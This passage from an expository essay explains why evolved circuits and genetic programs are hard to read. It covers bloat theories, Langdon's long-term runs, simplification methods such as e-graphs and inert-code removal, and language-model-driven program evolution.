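Thompson evolved a slow oscillator in a simulation of 100 logic gates. Layzell gives each gate's delay as about 1 nanosecond, yet the output repeated every 250,000 nanoseconds. The circuit ran two fast oscillations at nearly the same frequency and used their beat, the slow throb heard when two guitar strings are slightly out of tune. Gordon and Bentley add that a clustering program found no significant modules in the circuit. Both the trick and the lack of modules arose without any hidden physics. But because a simulation exposes every signal, analysts could work out the trick.

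John Koza's group evolved another holistic design in simulation, a filter that sends low notes to one loudspeaker and high notes to another. Engineers build two independent filters for this, one per loudspeaker, but the evolved circuit had many connections between the two halves.

A search can also exploit quirks in a simulator. Gordon and Bentley report that Koza's group could not build many of its analog circuits, partly because the simulator allowed extremely high currents that no real component would survive. Like the radio, these designs relied heavily on the physics of the environment in which they evolved, although here that physics was false. They are easier to investigate than the radio because the simulator's code fully specifies that environment.

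### Multipliers that fit a truth table

Julian Miller and his colleagues removed timing as well. They evolved arithmetic circuits from simulated gates with no feedback, so the output depended only on the present input and a truth table fully described each circuit's behaviour. They hoped to learn new design principles from the evolved circuits.

Comparing evolved one-bit and two-bit adders revealed the ripple-carry principle, in which each column passes its carry to the next, as in addition on paper. Engineers already knew the principle, but nobody had built it into the search.

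In *Principles in the Evolutionary Design of Digital Circuits* (2000), Miller, Job and Vassilev reported evolved three-bit multipliers with 20 percent fewer two-input gates than the most efficient conventional design they knew of.

A two-bit multiplier shows how such savings can make a circuit harder to read. Suppose the two numbers are a₁a₀ and b₁b₀. A textbook design uses four AND gates to form the products a₀b₀, a₁b₀, a₀b₁ and a₁b₁. The first product is the lowest bit of the answer. A half-adder, made of an XOR gate and an AND gate, adds the two middle products to give the second bit and a carry. A second half-adder adds that carry to a₁b₁ to give the top two bits. The design uses eight gates in total.

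The last AND gate is unnecessary. The carry is 1 only when all four input bits are 1, and then a₁b₁ is also 1, so the carry always equals the top bit of the answer. Removing the gate leaves seven, but the carry wire now also supplies the top bit, and the second half-adder is reduced to its XOR gate. A reader looking for half-adders will find only one complete one. A few lines of algebra explain the missing gate in a circuit this small, but in a larger circuit many such simplifications could overlap.

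Miller's group also used data-mining software to look for principles in the two-bit and three-bit multipliers, but Gordon and Bentley name none that it had found. Some evolved circuits may not follow a general principle. A three-bit multiplier has 64 possible inputs, and when Miller and Thomson scored candidates on only some of them, the search never found a circuit that multiplied correctly for all 64, even when they drew a fresh sample every generation. Selection rewarded correct rows of the truth table, and a circuit can get some rows right without following a rule that extends to the others.

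### Short programs that baffle

Size cannot explain all of the difficulty either. In *Superoptimizer* (1987), Henry Massalin described a program that tries sequences of machine instructions, shortest first, until one computes the required function. This search is exhaustive rather than evolutionary, but it also selects programs without regard to legibility.

One well-known result finds the sign of a number x, which is 1 if x is positive, 0 if it is zero and −1 if it is negative. A programmer would normally write two comparisons and some jumps. Massalin's superoptimizer found four arithmetic instructions with no comparisons at all. They use a second register, y, which may start with any value, and a flag, a single bit that stores the carry or borrow from the previous instruction:

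| Instruction | x = 5 | x = 0 | x = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add x to itself | x = 10, flag 0 | x = 0, flag 0 | x = −10, flag 1 |
| Subtract y and the flag from y | y = 0, flag 0 | y = 0, flag 0 | y = −1, flag 1 |
| Replace x with 0 − x − flag | x = −10, flag 1 | x = 0, flag 0 | x = 9, flag 1 |
| Add y and the flag to y | y = 1 | y = 0 | y = −1 |

The first instruction doubles x, but only to push its sign bit into the flag. The third changes x again only to set the flag to 1 unless the original number was zero, and nothing uses the new value of x. All four instructions are simple and contribute to the result, but a reader who expects them to serve their usual purposes will be misled. With the table written out, the code takes a few minutes to understand.

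### Gravitational-wave detectors and radio chips

Recent searches have produced the same kind of surprise on a larger scale. *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2025) describes a computer search for better layouts of lasers, mirrors and other optical parts. The search follows the gradient of the score, so it is less blind than evolution, but nothing in it favors layouts that physicists can understand either. In simulation, the best designs increased the observable volume of the universe by up to 50 times, equivalent to seeing about 3.7 times as far.

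Quanta Magazine reported in 2025 that the team had needed months to understand one of the program's designs, which added a three-kilometer ring where light circulates before it reaches the detector. The team's explanation, which other physicists can use, is that the ring probably reduces quantum noise by a principle that Russian theorists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment.

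The radio chips designed by Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton are less readable. Karahan and colleagues (2024), in *Deep-learning Enabled Generalized Inverse Design of Multi-Port Radio-frequency and Sub-Terahertz Passives and Integrated Circuits*, trained a neural network to predict how an arbitrary pattern of metal would handle high-frequency signals. With these predictions, a search could test patterns quickly enough to finish a design in minutes. The patterns look random, and Sengupta has said that humans cannot really understand them.

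Anyone with the pattern can still calculate its behaviour from the laws of electromagnetism, which nobody could do for Thompson's circuit. But the engineers can't divide the pattern into parts with separate jobs, like the transformers and filters in a conventional design. The fields spread across the whole shape and every patch of metal may affect every signal, so there may be no explanation shorter than the calculation.

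### What remains when the physics is under control

Sekanina (2005), in *Evolutionary Approach to the Implementation Problem*, wrote that evolution can satisfy a specification, but that we generally do not understand how and why the resulting system computes. This description fits Layzell's oscillators well, but it is too sweeping for the beat oscillator and the small adders, which people did explain.

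Controlling the substrate removes unrecorded causes. A clocked circuit that works in a digital simulator has no hidden timer, and a simulated multiplier has no aerial. The reader then has the complete design and can test any part of it without wondering whether something outside it, such as a soldering iron, affects the result. Bird and Layzell point out that constraining the search also prevents it from finding new sensors.

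The strangeness that remains comes from searching for performance alone. It includes circuits with no modules, wires that serve two functions, and instructions whose useful effect is a by-product. People took minutes to months to explain such designs, and the Princeton patterns may never have a simple explanation. But none of these searches rewarded concealment, and the designs that people did explain each relied on a compact trick that they could check.

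## Why do evolved programs fill with code that does nothing?

Genetic programming applies blind search to computer programs. A program's text fully specifies what it does, whereas an evolved circuit can contain a timer that its design doesn't record. Evolved programs are still hard to read, mainly because most of their code has no effect on the output. This inert code accumulates even though nobody asks for it, and specialists have argued about why since the early 1990s.

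### Programs as trees

In the classic form of genetic programming, each program is a tree. The leaves are inputs, every other node computes a function of the nodes directly below it, and the node at the top, the root, gives the program's output. This tree computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1:

```
          AND
        /     \
      OR       NAND
     /  \      /  \
    x    y    x    y
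```

If both inputs are 1, the OR node gives 1. The NAND node, which outputs 0 only when both of its inputs are 1, gives 0, so the root gives 0. The tree is right in all four cases and scores 4.

Crossover copies one parent, picks a random node in the copy, and replaces that node and everything below it with a random subtree from the other parent. Suppose it replaces the NAND node and its two leaves with a single leaf y. The child computes (x OR y) AND y, which equals y and is right in only two of the four cases.

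Now suppose that the leftmost leaf, x, had grown into this expression in an earlier generation:

x OR ((x AND (x NOR x)) AND S)

NOR outputs 1 only when both inputs are 0, so x NOR x means NOT x, and x AND NOT x is always 0. The AND with S is then also 0, whatever S contains, so the whole expression equals x. If S has 85 of the tree's 99 nodes, a randomly placed crossover lands in S 86 percent of the time, and the child then works exactly as well as its parent. The seven-node tree has no subtree that crossover can always replace without affecting the output.

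### Growth without improvement

John Koza's 1992 book *Genetic Programming* mentioned that evolved programs tend to be longer than they need to be. Other researchers soon noticed that average program size typically stays roughly level for some generations, then climbs rapidly while fitness hardly changes. Some growth is legitimate, because runs usually start with random trees that may be too small to solve the problem. Growth that hardly improves fitness, called bloat, wastes memory and computing time and makes programs hard to interpret.

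Riccardo Poli and Nicholas McPhee later derived an equation that any explanation of bloat has to respect. When two trees swap subtrees, one child gains exactly as many nodes as the other loses. Crossover therefore leaves the average size unchanged, and the expected average in the next generation depends only on which parents selection picks:

E[μ(t+1)] = Σ ℓ × p(ℓ, t)

Here μ is the average size, the sum runs over all sizes ℓ, and p(ℓ, t) is the probability that selection picks a program of size ℓ in generation t. Let Φ(ℓ, t) be the proportion of programs that have size ℓ. Subtracting the current average gives the expected change:

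E[μ(t+1) − μ(t)] = Σ ℓ × (p(ℓ, t) − Φ(ℓ, t))

Without selection, the computer picks parents at random, so the probability of picking a program of a given size (p) equals that size's share of the population (Φ), and the expected change in average size is zero. If half the programs have 5 nodes and half have 15, the average is 10. If selection then picks the longer ones 60 percent of the time, the expected average becomes 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 15 = 11.

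Langdon and Poli (1997), in *Fitness Causes Bloat*, evolved programs to steer a simulated ant along a broken trail of food, with and without selection for fitness. From the comparison, they concluded that selection causes programs to grow. The rival theories of bloat therefore all try to explain why selection would favor longer programs when the extra code does nothing useful, and they can all be partly right.

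### Protection against crossover

The oldest answer, illustrated by the padded XOR tree, is that inert code protects a program's offspring from damage by crossover. Most crossovers that hit working code damage it. A tree with a lot of inert code has many places where a cut is harmless, so its children are more likely to work as well as it does. The padding therefore helps the tree leave more successful descendants, even though it doesn't improve the tree's own performance. In his 1994 thesis, Walter Tackett credits this explanation to Andrew Singleton, and Lee Altenberg and Peter Angeline discussed related ideas the same year.

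Terence Soule tested this idea in his dissertation on three problems from very different fields. He concluded that protection definitely causes growth but cannot account for all of it. In *An Analysis of the Causes of Code Growth in Genetic Programming*, Soule and Heckendorn (2002) added small mutations to single nodes and found that programs grew more. This is what one would expect if padding protects programs, since the added mutations increase the risk of damage.

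Ratle and Sebag removed crossover in *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming*. Their system stores a probability for each grammar rule for building formulas, generates every population from scratch using those probabilities, and raises the probabilities of the rules that the best formulas used. They tested it on rediscovering a law of how certain materials stretch. Program size stayed almost constant, while in ordinary genetic programming it dipped and then rose exponentially. The better of their two versions found the exact law in 5 of 20 runs, so the search evidently did not need inert code.

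This result is compatible with protection, but several other explanations also predict no bloat under the conditions Ratle and Sebag used. They had removed inheritance from individual parents along with crossover, and they had also capped the depth of the formulas.

### More long programs than short ones

Langdon and Poli proposed an explanation that does not depend on crossover. There are usually many more long programs than short ones that produce a given behaviour, so a search that wanders among equally fit programs should tend to find longer ones.

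The number of differently shaped binary trees with n function nodes is the nth Catalan number:

C_n = (1 / (2n + 1)) × (2n + 1 choose n)

Such a tree has n + 1 leaves. With four functions (AND, OR, NAND and NOR) and two inputs, the number of programs of that size is C_n × 4^n × 2^(n+1). The following table counts these programs and those among them that compute XOR, treating mirror images as different:

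| Nodes in the tree | Shapes | Programs | Programs that compute XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 5,120 | 16 |
| 9 | 14 | 114,688 | 256 |
| 11 | 42 | 2,752,512 | 6,656 |

No smaller tree computes XOR. The share of trees that compute it stays between 0.2 and 0.3 percent, but their number grows more than 400-fold with only four extra nodes. Langdon and Poli have shown more generally, for several kinds of program, that the share of programs with any particular behaviour hardly changes above a certain length, so the number with that behaviour keeps growing with the total number of programs.

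Longer programs certainly outnumber shorter ones, but a population that breeds by crossover does not sample all programs evenly, because it rearranges pieces of the programs it already has. The size equation implies that if every program in the population is equally fit, the expected average size stays the same however many longer programs exist. Their abundance can therefore cause growth under subtree crossover only if something also gives longer programs an advantage in selection. Soule and Heckendorn, who call this explanation drift, found evidence that seemed to refute it. The damage to fitness was clearly related to the size of the subtree that crossover removed, but much more weakly to the size of the subtree it inserted, and drift alone does not explain that difference.

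### Removal bias and crossover bias

Soule and James Foster had already based an explanation on this asymmetry. Inert code tends to be low in the tree, where subtrees are small. A crossover is certain to be harmless if it removes only inert code, which limits the size of the removed piece. The inserted piece has no such limit, because anything placed in an inert region is harmless. In the padded XOR tree, a cut inside S can remove at most 85 nodes but could insert 500. Children that lost a large piece have often lost code they needed, so the children that keep their parents' fitness are larger than their parents on average. Soule's dissertation reported that this removal bias does occur and produces enough growth to account for what protection leaves unexplained.

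In 2007, Stephen Dignum and Poli proposed another theory, crossover bias, which doesn't depend on inert code as removal bias does. Crossover changes the spread of tree sizes but not their average. Moving a large piece from one tree to another produces one very small tree and one very large one. After many rounds, the population contains a few very large trees and many tiny ones. Tiny trees can rarely solve the problem, so selection discards them, which raises the average size of the remaining parents. The next round of crossover makes more tiny trees, and the cycle repeats.

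The mathematics comes from Poli, Langdon and Dignum (2006), in *On the Limiting Distribution of Program Sizes in Tree-based Genetic Programming*. For binary trees, they predict that crossover alone will drive the proportion of trees with n function nodes towards

Pr(n) = (1 − 2p) × (2n + 1 choose n) × (1 − p)^(n+1) × p^n

where p is a constant fixed by the average size. They could not prove the formula, but simulated populations of 100,000 trees matched it closely after 500 generations. For an average size of about 27 nodes, p is about 0.397, and the formula gives Pr(0) ≈ 0.125. One tree in eight is then a single leaf, which cannot compute XOR or anything else that depends on two inputs.

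Programs can also grow without crossover. In a second paper, Langdon and Poli evolved the ant using mutation instead, and the programs still grew, again because of selection. The protection theory can be extended to this case because mutations also do damage, but crossover bias can't explain it because that theory depends on the sizes of the trees that crossover produces. So no single mechanism explains every case of bloat. Protection and removal bias have the most direct experimental support, and crossover bias probably matters most early in a run, when the trees are small enough for crossover to produce many tiny ones.

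### Thousands of generations after the solution

Most runs stop soon after the search finds a solution. Langdon (2017), in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, let runs continue past that point to see where bloat leads. The task was the 6-input multiplexer, in which two inputs form an address that selects which of the other four to pass on. Six inputs allow 64 cases, so a perfect program scores 64. Langdon used a population of 500, the four functions from the XOR example, and crossover without mutation. To choose each parent, the computer picked seven programs at random and took the best.

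Trees kept growing long after the first perfect one appeared. In the run that Langdon plotted, every program in the population first scored a perfect 64 in generation 312. The run ended in generation 5,355, when crossover produced a tree that reached the limit of a million nodes. Effective code, meaning code that affects the output, averaged just 497 nodes.

One perfect program from generation 400 of a typical run had 15,495 nodes, of which 111 were effective. Another, from 100 generations later, had 16,831 nodes, of which 141 were effective, mostly the same ones as before. By generation 4,000 the trees ranged from 843 to 328,723 nodes, but Langdon could draw the effective code of the whole population as a single tree of 721 nodes. Almost every program shared 82 of those nodes. This working core sits around the root and changes little over thousands of generations.

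Below the core are subtrees that give the same output in all 64 cases, which Langdon calls constants. Any code beneath a constant could be replaced with a 0 or 1 without changing the program's output. Over the 500 generations after generation 312, crossover changed only code beneath a constant in 99.6 percent of children, or about 498 per generation. On average, 1.9 of these fell short of a perfect score. The other 0.4 percent, about two children per generation, had changes elsewhere, and an average of 0.8 of them fell short. A child with changes elsewhere was therefore about 100 times as likely to have an imperfect score.

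These runs also allow a comparison of two of the theories. Langdon examined 6,695 children from a typical run that scored worse than their parents, both of which had perfect scores. Just over half of the children were smaller than the parent that supplied their root, 30 percent were larger, and the rest were the same size. Removing code was therefore somewhat more harmful than adding it, as removal bias requires. But 90 percent of the parents that supplied the roots were smaller than average, and they differed from the average by much more than crossover changed the size of their children. At this stage, bloat seems to continue mainly because small trees have more damaged children.

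If so, bloat should eventually undermine itself. Once trees are so large that crossover rarely hits the core, nearly all children are equally fit, selection has almost nothing to act on, and tree size drifts up and down at random. Langdon expected the balance to lie near

tree size ≈ population size × size of the core

which is 500 × 497, or about 250,000 nodes, for the multiplexer runs. He tested this in ten runs with only 50 programs each, no size limit and 100,000 generations, where he expected a limit near 25,000. The largest trees had between 3.6 million and 115 million nodes, so the limit is a loose one. But the trees did shrink again, and the average size at the end of each run was at most 6 percent of that run's maximum. The typical average over all ten runs was about 42,500 nodes. Long programs still vastly outnumbered short ones when the trees shrank, so abundance alone could not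 keep them growing.

### How information gets lost on the way to the root

Constants arise easily because most functions destroy information. If an addition gives 8, nobody can tell whether the inputs were 3 and 5 or 2 and 6. Langdon measures the information in a multiplexer node's output by its entropy:

S = −64 × (p log₂ p + q log₂ q)

where p is the fraction of the 64 cases in which the output is 1, and q is the fraction in which it is 0. Entropy is highest when the output is 1 in exactly half the cases, and zero when the output never varies. A chain of AND nodes shows how quickly it can fall:

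| Subtree | Cases with output 1 | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| D0 | 32 | 64 |
| D0 AND D1 | 16 | 51.92 |
| D0 AND D1 AND D2 AND D3 | 4 | 21.59 |
| all six inputs joined by AND | 1 | 7.43 |
| the same, AND (NOT D0) | 0 | 0 |

The decline is not always this steady, because a NAND of two NANDs can have higher entropy than either of them alone. But no node can pass on more information than its two inputs supply together, and most pass on less. The deeper a leaf is, the more nodes there are where other branches can mask its influence.

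Disturbances die out for the same reason. If crossover changes one input of an AND node, the node's output changes only in cases where the other input is 1. If the other input is 1 in half the cases at every level, a disturbance that starts ten levels down reaches the root in about one case in 1,024. The disturbance never reaches the root if the other input at any level is always 0.

The padded XOR tree has two kinds of protection against crossover, one stronger than the other. S is completely safe, because the 0 beside it cancels anything that crossover puts there. Langdon reserves the word "intron" for such code. The subtree x AND (x NOR x) also outputs a constant 0, but it could break. If crossover replaced its first x with x NAND y, the subtree would output 1 whenever x is 0, and S could affect the program's output. With both inputs at 0, the program would output whatever S gave. True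 introns were too rare to explain how uniform the fitness of Langdon's populations became. Most of the protection came from breakable constants, and those that survived thousands of generations had so much information loss beneath them that they seldom broke.

Langdon (2022), in *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, found the same effect in programs that do exact arithmetic on 32-bit whole numbers, so it is not limited to Boolean functions, which output a single bit. He evolved ten populations of 50,000 programs for 1,000 generations to produce the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. He then took one program tree from each population, overwrote the value at one node with a random number while the program was running, and repeated this for every node and every test case. In 99.7 percent of more than 9.7 million trials, the program's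 output did not change.

The fraction of disturbances that survived fell exponentially with depth, by a factor of 100 for every 14 to 23 levels. The size of the disturbance made almost no difference. For example, adding 1 to a value gave similar results to replacing it with a random one. Some disturbances stopped at a multiplication by zero. Most of the others stopped at a function that looks up one of the program's earlier answers and returns a default value if the request is invalid. An invalid request usually remained invalid after the disturbance, so the function still returned the default.

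Information loss also limits what evolution can achieve. In *Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Genetic Programming*, Langdon and Banzhaf (2022) spent up to a million generations evolving trees that compute with decimal numbers, and crossover produced programs of more than two billion instructions. The programs continued to improve, but Langdon and Banzhaf argue that their depth limited the improvement. A change deep in the tree can neither harm nor improve the program if its effect never reaches the root.

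### Programs that shuffle information

Trees are particularly prone to losing information because each node passes its result only to the node above it. A linear program is a list of instructions that read and write a small set of registers, as machine code does. A value can stay in one register while the program works on the others, and several later instructions can read it.

*Open-Ended Evolution with Linear Genetic Programming* (Langdon, 2025) reports runs that evolved linear programs to predict a chaotic time series. The runs lasted up to 100,000 generations and produced programs of up to 4 million instructions. Fitness was typically still improving late in the run, through hundreds of small gains. Crossover and mutation did little harm to most of the long, fit programs.

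*Long Term Evolution Experiments with Linear Genetic Programming* (Langdon, 2026) reports that the evolved programs lose information overall, until about as much remains as the correct answers contain. But almost all of the individual instructions move information between registers without losing any, even though the operations are not reversible.

An irreversible instruction does not always lose information. Suppose registers R1 and R2 hold the same number and the next instruction stores R2 + R3 in R1. The old number cannot be recovered from R1 alone, but R2 still holds a copy.

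The picture of a small working core surrounded by dead code fits the multiplexer trees better than the linear programs. In the trees, a constant cuts off everything beneath it from the output. In the linear programs, information about the inputs passes through millions of instructions without being destroyed, so a reader cannot dismiss a stretch of code by assuming that nothing gets through it. The program still may not need all those instructions. Two of them may undo each other, or one may move a number into a register that a later instruction overwrites before anything reads it. Information loss explains dead code in deep trees well, but the robustness of long linear programs must depend partly on something else, perhaps spare copies of the same information.

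Some of the bulk is repeated code. Langdon and Banzhaf, in *Repeated Sequences in Linear Genetic Programming Genomes*, found large numbers of repeated instruction sequences in programs bred by crossover, with longer repeats made up of shorter ones. The repeats were absent from programs bred by mutation or by a variant of crossover that takes its second parent from random code. The few effective instructions were both inside and outside the repeats, so a reader can't find the working code just by discarding them.

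### Shielded from variation, not from readers

None of these mechanisms depends on anyone reading the program. In Langdon's multiplexer runs, padding spread because it made crossover less likely to break the working code. Padding can protect code from random changes without hiding it from someone who can study the whole program.

The nodes with constant output that protect the working code in the multiplexer trees from crossover also make that code easy to find. Crossover cuts blindly, but a reader can run a tree on all 64 input combinations and mark every node whose output never varies. Nothing beneath a marked node affects the tree's output. The work grows in proportion to the size of the tree, so a computer can check a million nodes quickly. With many more inputs, nobody could test every combination, and pruning would carry the same risk as with the password program, that a part that looks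 inert might matter in an untested case.

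## Can the working part of an evolved program be found and read?

A reader can find some of the inert code in an evolved program without running it. Markus Brameier and Wolfgang Banzhaf describe a method for linear programs that works backwards from the last instruction, keeping a list of the registers whose values still matter. The list starts with only the output register. If an instruction writes to a register on the list, the method keeps the instruction, crosses that register off and then adds the registers that the instruction reads. Otherwise, it discards the instruction.

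The six-line program below receives x in register r1 and y in r2, and leaves its answer in r0. The table lists the lines from last to first, which is the order the method follows.

| Line | Instruction | Registers that matter afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | r1 := r0 × r2 | r0 | discard |
| 5 | r0 := r0 + r3 | r0 | keep |
| 4 | r2 := r3 − r1 | r0, r3 | discard |
| 3 | r3 := r2 × r2 | r0, r3 | keep |
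| 2 | r0 := r1 × r1 | r0, r2 | keep |
| 1 | r3 := r1 + r2 | r1, r2 | discard |

The three remaining lines compute x² + y². Line 1 has no effect because line 3 overwrites r3 before anything reads it. Line 4 has no effect because only line 6 reads its result, and nothing reads the result of line 6.

The method checks each instruction once, so the time it takes is proportional to the program's length and about the same as running the program on one test input. In one of Brameier and Banzhaf's experiments, about 80 percent of the code was inert in this way, and skipping it during scoring made runs 4.5 times faster. If the program has no loops or long jumps, the method never discards an instruction that could affect the output on any input.

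The same shortcut works for programs stored as graphs of numbered nodes. In *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming*, Kocherovsky and Banzhaf (2025) record beside each node whether it is active.

### Connected code that makes no difference

The backward pass keeps everything that might affect the output, including some code that doesn't. If evolution had inserted r3 := r3 + r1 and then r3 := r3 − r1 after line 3, the pass would keep both lines because the output depends on r3 at that point, even though the second line undoes the first. In a program tree, every node is connected to the root, so the pass would keep the entire tree, including all its inert code, such as the 85 nodes of padding in the XOR example.

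Pruning the program one instruction at a time can find some of this code. The work grows with the square of the program's length, which is often manageable. But pruning misses the two cancelling lines, because deleting either one alone changes the answer. Testing every pair of instructions would catch them, but other redundancies may involve three lines or ten, and there are too many larger groups to test them all.

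No known efficient method finds all the removable code in an evolved program, and there probably isn't one. A tool that could always reduce a Boolean expression to its shortest form efficiently would also solve the satisfiability problem efficiently, because an expression that never outputs 1 would reduce to 0.

No method, however long it runs, can find all the inert code in programs with unrestricted loops. A line added to the end of a program to change its output has an effect only if the program eventually reaches it. A perfect detector of inert code could therefore determine whether any given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

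Evolved programs are usually easier than these worst cases. Most have no loops, or only loops with a fixed limit, so they always stop. Crossover and mutation are most likely to break redundancies that depend on many instructions working together, so the redundancies that survive are probably simpler on the whole. A reader only needs a program short enough to understand, which may be much longer than the shortest possible one.

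### Comparing subtrees by their outputs

Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024), in *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, simplify trees using the outputs that the computer already calculates when it scores them. Each subtree produces one output per training case. The algorithm treats two subtrees in the same program as equivalent if their outputs match to five decimal places on every case. It finds the largest subtree that has a smaller equivalent, replaces it with its smallest equivalent, and repeats this until no subtree has a smaller equivalent.

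A large subtree that equals the input X₀ in every training case therefore becomes X₀ in a single step, whatever it contains. The algorithm can also match distant branches, replacing X₁ + X₁ + X₁ with 3 × X₁ if the shorter version occurs anywhere else in the tree.

Banzhaf and Bakurov call the simplified tree the phenotype. They also made approximate phenotypes by letting the algorithm swap subtrees whose outputs were similar but not identical. At the strictest of four settings, it could swap the most similar 2.5 percent of all subtree pairs in the tree, and at the loosest, 20 percent.

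The tests used five real datasets: Boston house prices, how well the body absorbs drugs taken by mouth, the heating needs of buildings, the slump of concrete, and the strength of concrete. Each of the 30 runs evolved 100 programs for 100 generations, with no limit on tree depth. Exact simplification made the average program two to three times shorter, and approximate simplification made it 10 to 20 times shorter. The exactly simplified programs still grew during a run, but much more slowly than the full trees.

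Approximate simplification is less useful than the small size of its results suggests. It reduced the average error of the population but made the best programs worse, and those are the ones people want to read. With coarser approximation, the best score hardly improved over the whole run. In one example from the concrete slump data, the strictest setting removed nothing more than exact simplification had, and the three looser settings each left a single node, which is easy to read but explains almost nothing about the original program.

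Exact simplification can also change a formula's predictions, because "equivalent" means equal on the training inputs. Suppose no concrete in the training data contained fly ash, and an evolved formula includes the amount of fly ash multiplied by some large expression. That term equals 0 in every training case, so the algorithm may replace it with any smaller subtree that also equals 0 in all of those cases. The simplified formula could then give a different prediction for concrete that contains fly ash, and someone who read only the simplified version would not know that the original treated such concrete differently.

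In Banzhaf and Bakurov's runs, the best programs scored almost the same before and after exact simplification, including on held-out data. But held-out data from the same source would also contain no fly ash, and testing on such data would likewise miss a trigger like the one in the password program.

The algorithm also misses some obvious simplifications, because it can only use subtrees that the program already contains. For example, it leaves X₁ + X₁ unchanged if 2 × X₁ does not appear in the tree.

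### Rewriting formulas by rules

The rules of algebra don't depend on training data. The identity x + x = 2x holds for every number x, and a simplifier can replace x + x with 2x even if 2x wasn't in the original program. But ordinary simplifiers apply one rule at a time and discard the old expression, so an early choice can prevent a better simplification later.

Equality saturation avoids this by keeping every version. It stores them in an equality graph, or e-graph, which groups expressions known to be equal. In (x + x)/x, where x is not 0, the rule x + x = 2x adds 2x to the group that contains x + x. The division refers to that whole group, so the e-graph now also contains 2x/x, and cancelling the common factor adds 2 to the full expression's group. The software keeps applying rules until they produce nothing new, then picks the shortest member of that group, which is 2.

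*Reducing Overparameterization of Symbolic Regression Models with Equality Saturation* (Olivetti de França and Kronberger, 2023) applied this to symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of data. Evolved formulas often contain more adjustable constants than they need. For example, θ₁x/θ₂ fits the same data as θx, but a reader who sees two fitted values may look for a meaning in each when only their ratio matters. Equality saturation reduced the number of constants to the minimum with high probability, much more consistently than SymPy, a widely used algebra package.

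*Equality Graph Assisted Symbolic Regression* (2025), by the same two researchers, describes the method's limits. The software can apply some rules to their own results forever, so the graph may grow exponentially, and the software usually stops before finding every equivalent form. Two expressions in the same group are equal wherever the rules are valid, but expressions in different groups may also be equal.

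Most recent work uses e-graphs to speed up the search itself. Kronberger and others had found that up to 60 percent of the formulas genetic programming tried were equivalent to earlier ones. *Improving Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression with Equality Graphs* (2025) therefore adds an e-graph to the evolutionary search, and *EGG-SR* extends the idea to searches guided by reinforcement learning and language models.

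These tools have not made evolved programs readable in general. In *Minimalist Genetic Programming*, Trujillo (2026) still calls bloat one of the main obstacles to interpretability and writes that most current forms of genetic programming struggle to produce interpretable models consistently.

### Understanding what is left

Once the padding is gone, somebody still has to work out what the remaining code does. Wolfson, Zakov and colleagues, in *Have Your Spaghetti and Eat it Too*, evolved programs that find a given number, the key, in a sorted list. In 35 of 50 runs, the search produced a program that made no errors on lists of up to 5,000 items. One of these programs had 50 nodes, which Wolfson and colleagues cut by hand to 14:

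```
INDEX = (M0 + M1) / 2
if KEY > list[INDEX]:
    M0 = (M0 + M1) / 2
    INDEX = M1
else:
    M1 = (M0 + M1) / 2
```

The program repeats these lines a fixed number of times and then returns INDEX. M0 and M1 mark the ends of the stretch of the list that may contain the key. In each round, the program checks the middle item and moves one end there, halving the stretch. This is binary search, a standard algorithm.

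The line INDEX = M1 matters only in the last round. It looks pointless because in every earlier round, the next round immediately overwrites INDEX. In the last round, the stretch may have only two items left, and the midpoint, rounded down, is always the lower one. Without the line, the program could never return the upper item. A human programmer would more likely have set M0 to one past the midpoint.

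Wolfson and colleagues had made the task easier by supplying the midpoint formula as a building block. When they removed it and a formula had to evolve instead, 12 of 50 runs still succeeded.

Already knowing binary search also helped the readers. For less familiar algorithms, Wolfson and colleagues propose comparing the best programs from many separate runs and grouping similar subtrees. Code that recurs in independently evolved programs probably does something necessary. Biologists use similar reasoning when they find nearly the same stretch of DNA in many species.

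### Knocking out instructions in Avida

In Avida, a research system for studying evolution, programs copy themselves and compete for processor time. In their 2003 Nature paper, *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features*, Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Christoph Adami gave these programs extra processor time for computing any of nine logic functions. The hardest was EQU, which outputs 1 when two bits are equal. The only logic instruction available was NAND, and computing EQU takes at least five NAND operations, plus instructions to move the numbers around.

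EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In another 50 populations, where the researchers rewarded EQU but none of the simpler functions, it never evolved.

Lenski and his colleagues found the code responsible for each function by replacing each instruction in turn with one that does nothing and checking which functions the organism lost. In the population they examined most closely, the first organism to compute EQU had 60 instructions and needed 35 of them to do so. It would be hard to explain from the finished program alone how blind search had assembled 35 instructions that all depend on one another.

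The researchers had recorded every ancestor, however, and could follow the lineage through 111 steps. The ancestors had already evolved simpler logic functions, and EQU built on these. Across the populations, the first organisms to compute EQU differed from their parents by only one or two mutations. In the 111-step lineage, the next-to-last mutation was harmful when it appeared, but EQU disappeared when the researchers reversed it in the descendant.

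The ancestry shows how the 35 instructions came together, and the knockouts show that each is necessary. To learn what a given instruction contributes to the calculation, somebody would still have to trace the values through the registers. Single knockouts can also miss useful instructions, because if either of two instructions can do a job alone, removing just one of them changes nothing.

### Programs written by language models

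In newer systems, a large language model makes the changes, so the variation is no longer random. The system gives the model one or more high-scoring programs and prompts it for a better one, then tests the result and keeps it if it scores well. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) credits FunSearch (2024) and AlphaEvolve (2025), both published by Google DeepMind, with establishing this approach. The models learned from code that people wrote for each other, so one might expect their programs to stay readable. Trujillo cites FunSearch for the point that experts can learn from a readable evolved program and improve on it.

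Pelleriti and colleagues analyzed 121 runs that used four such systems and five language models. The best program typically grew to 1.33 times its starting length over a run on mathematical problems, and hardly grew on programming-contest problems. This is far less growth than in Langdon's experiments, which produced million-node trees. But each run lasted only 100 rounds, and the best program was typically just six edits away from the starting program on the mathematical problems and four on the contest problems. These programs had little opportunity to accumulate unneeded code, so the result does not show that a language model would keep a program free of it for thousands of generations.

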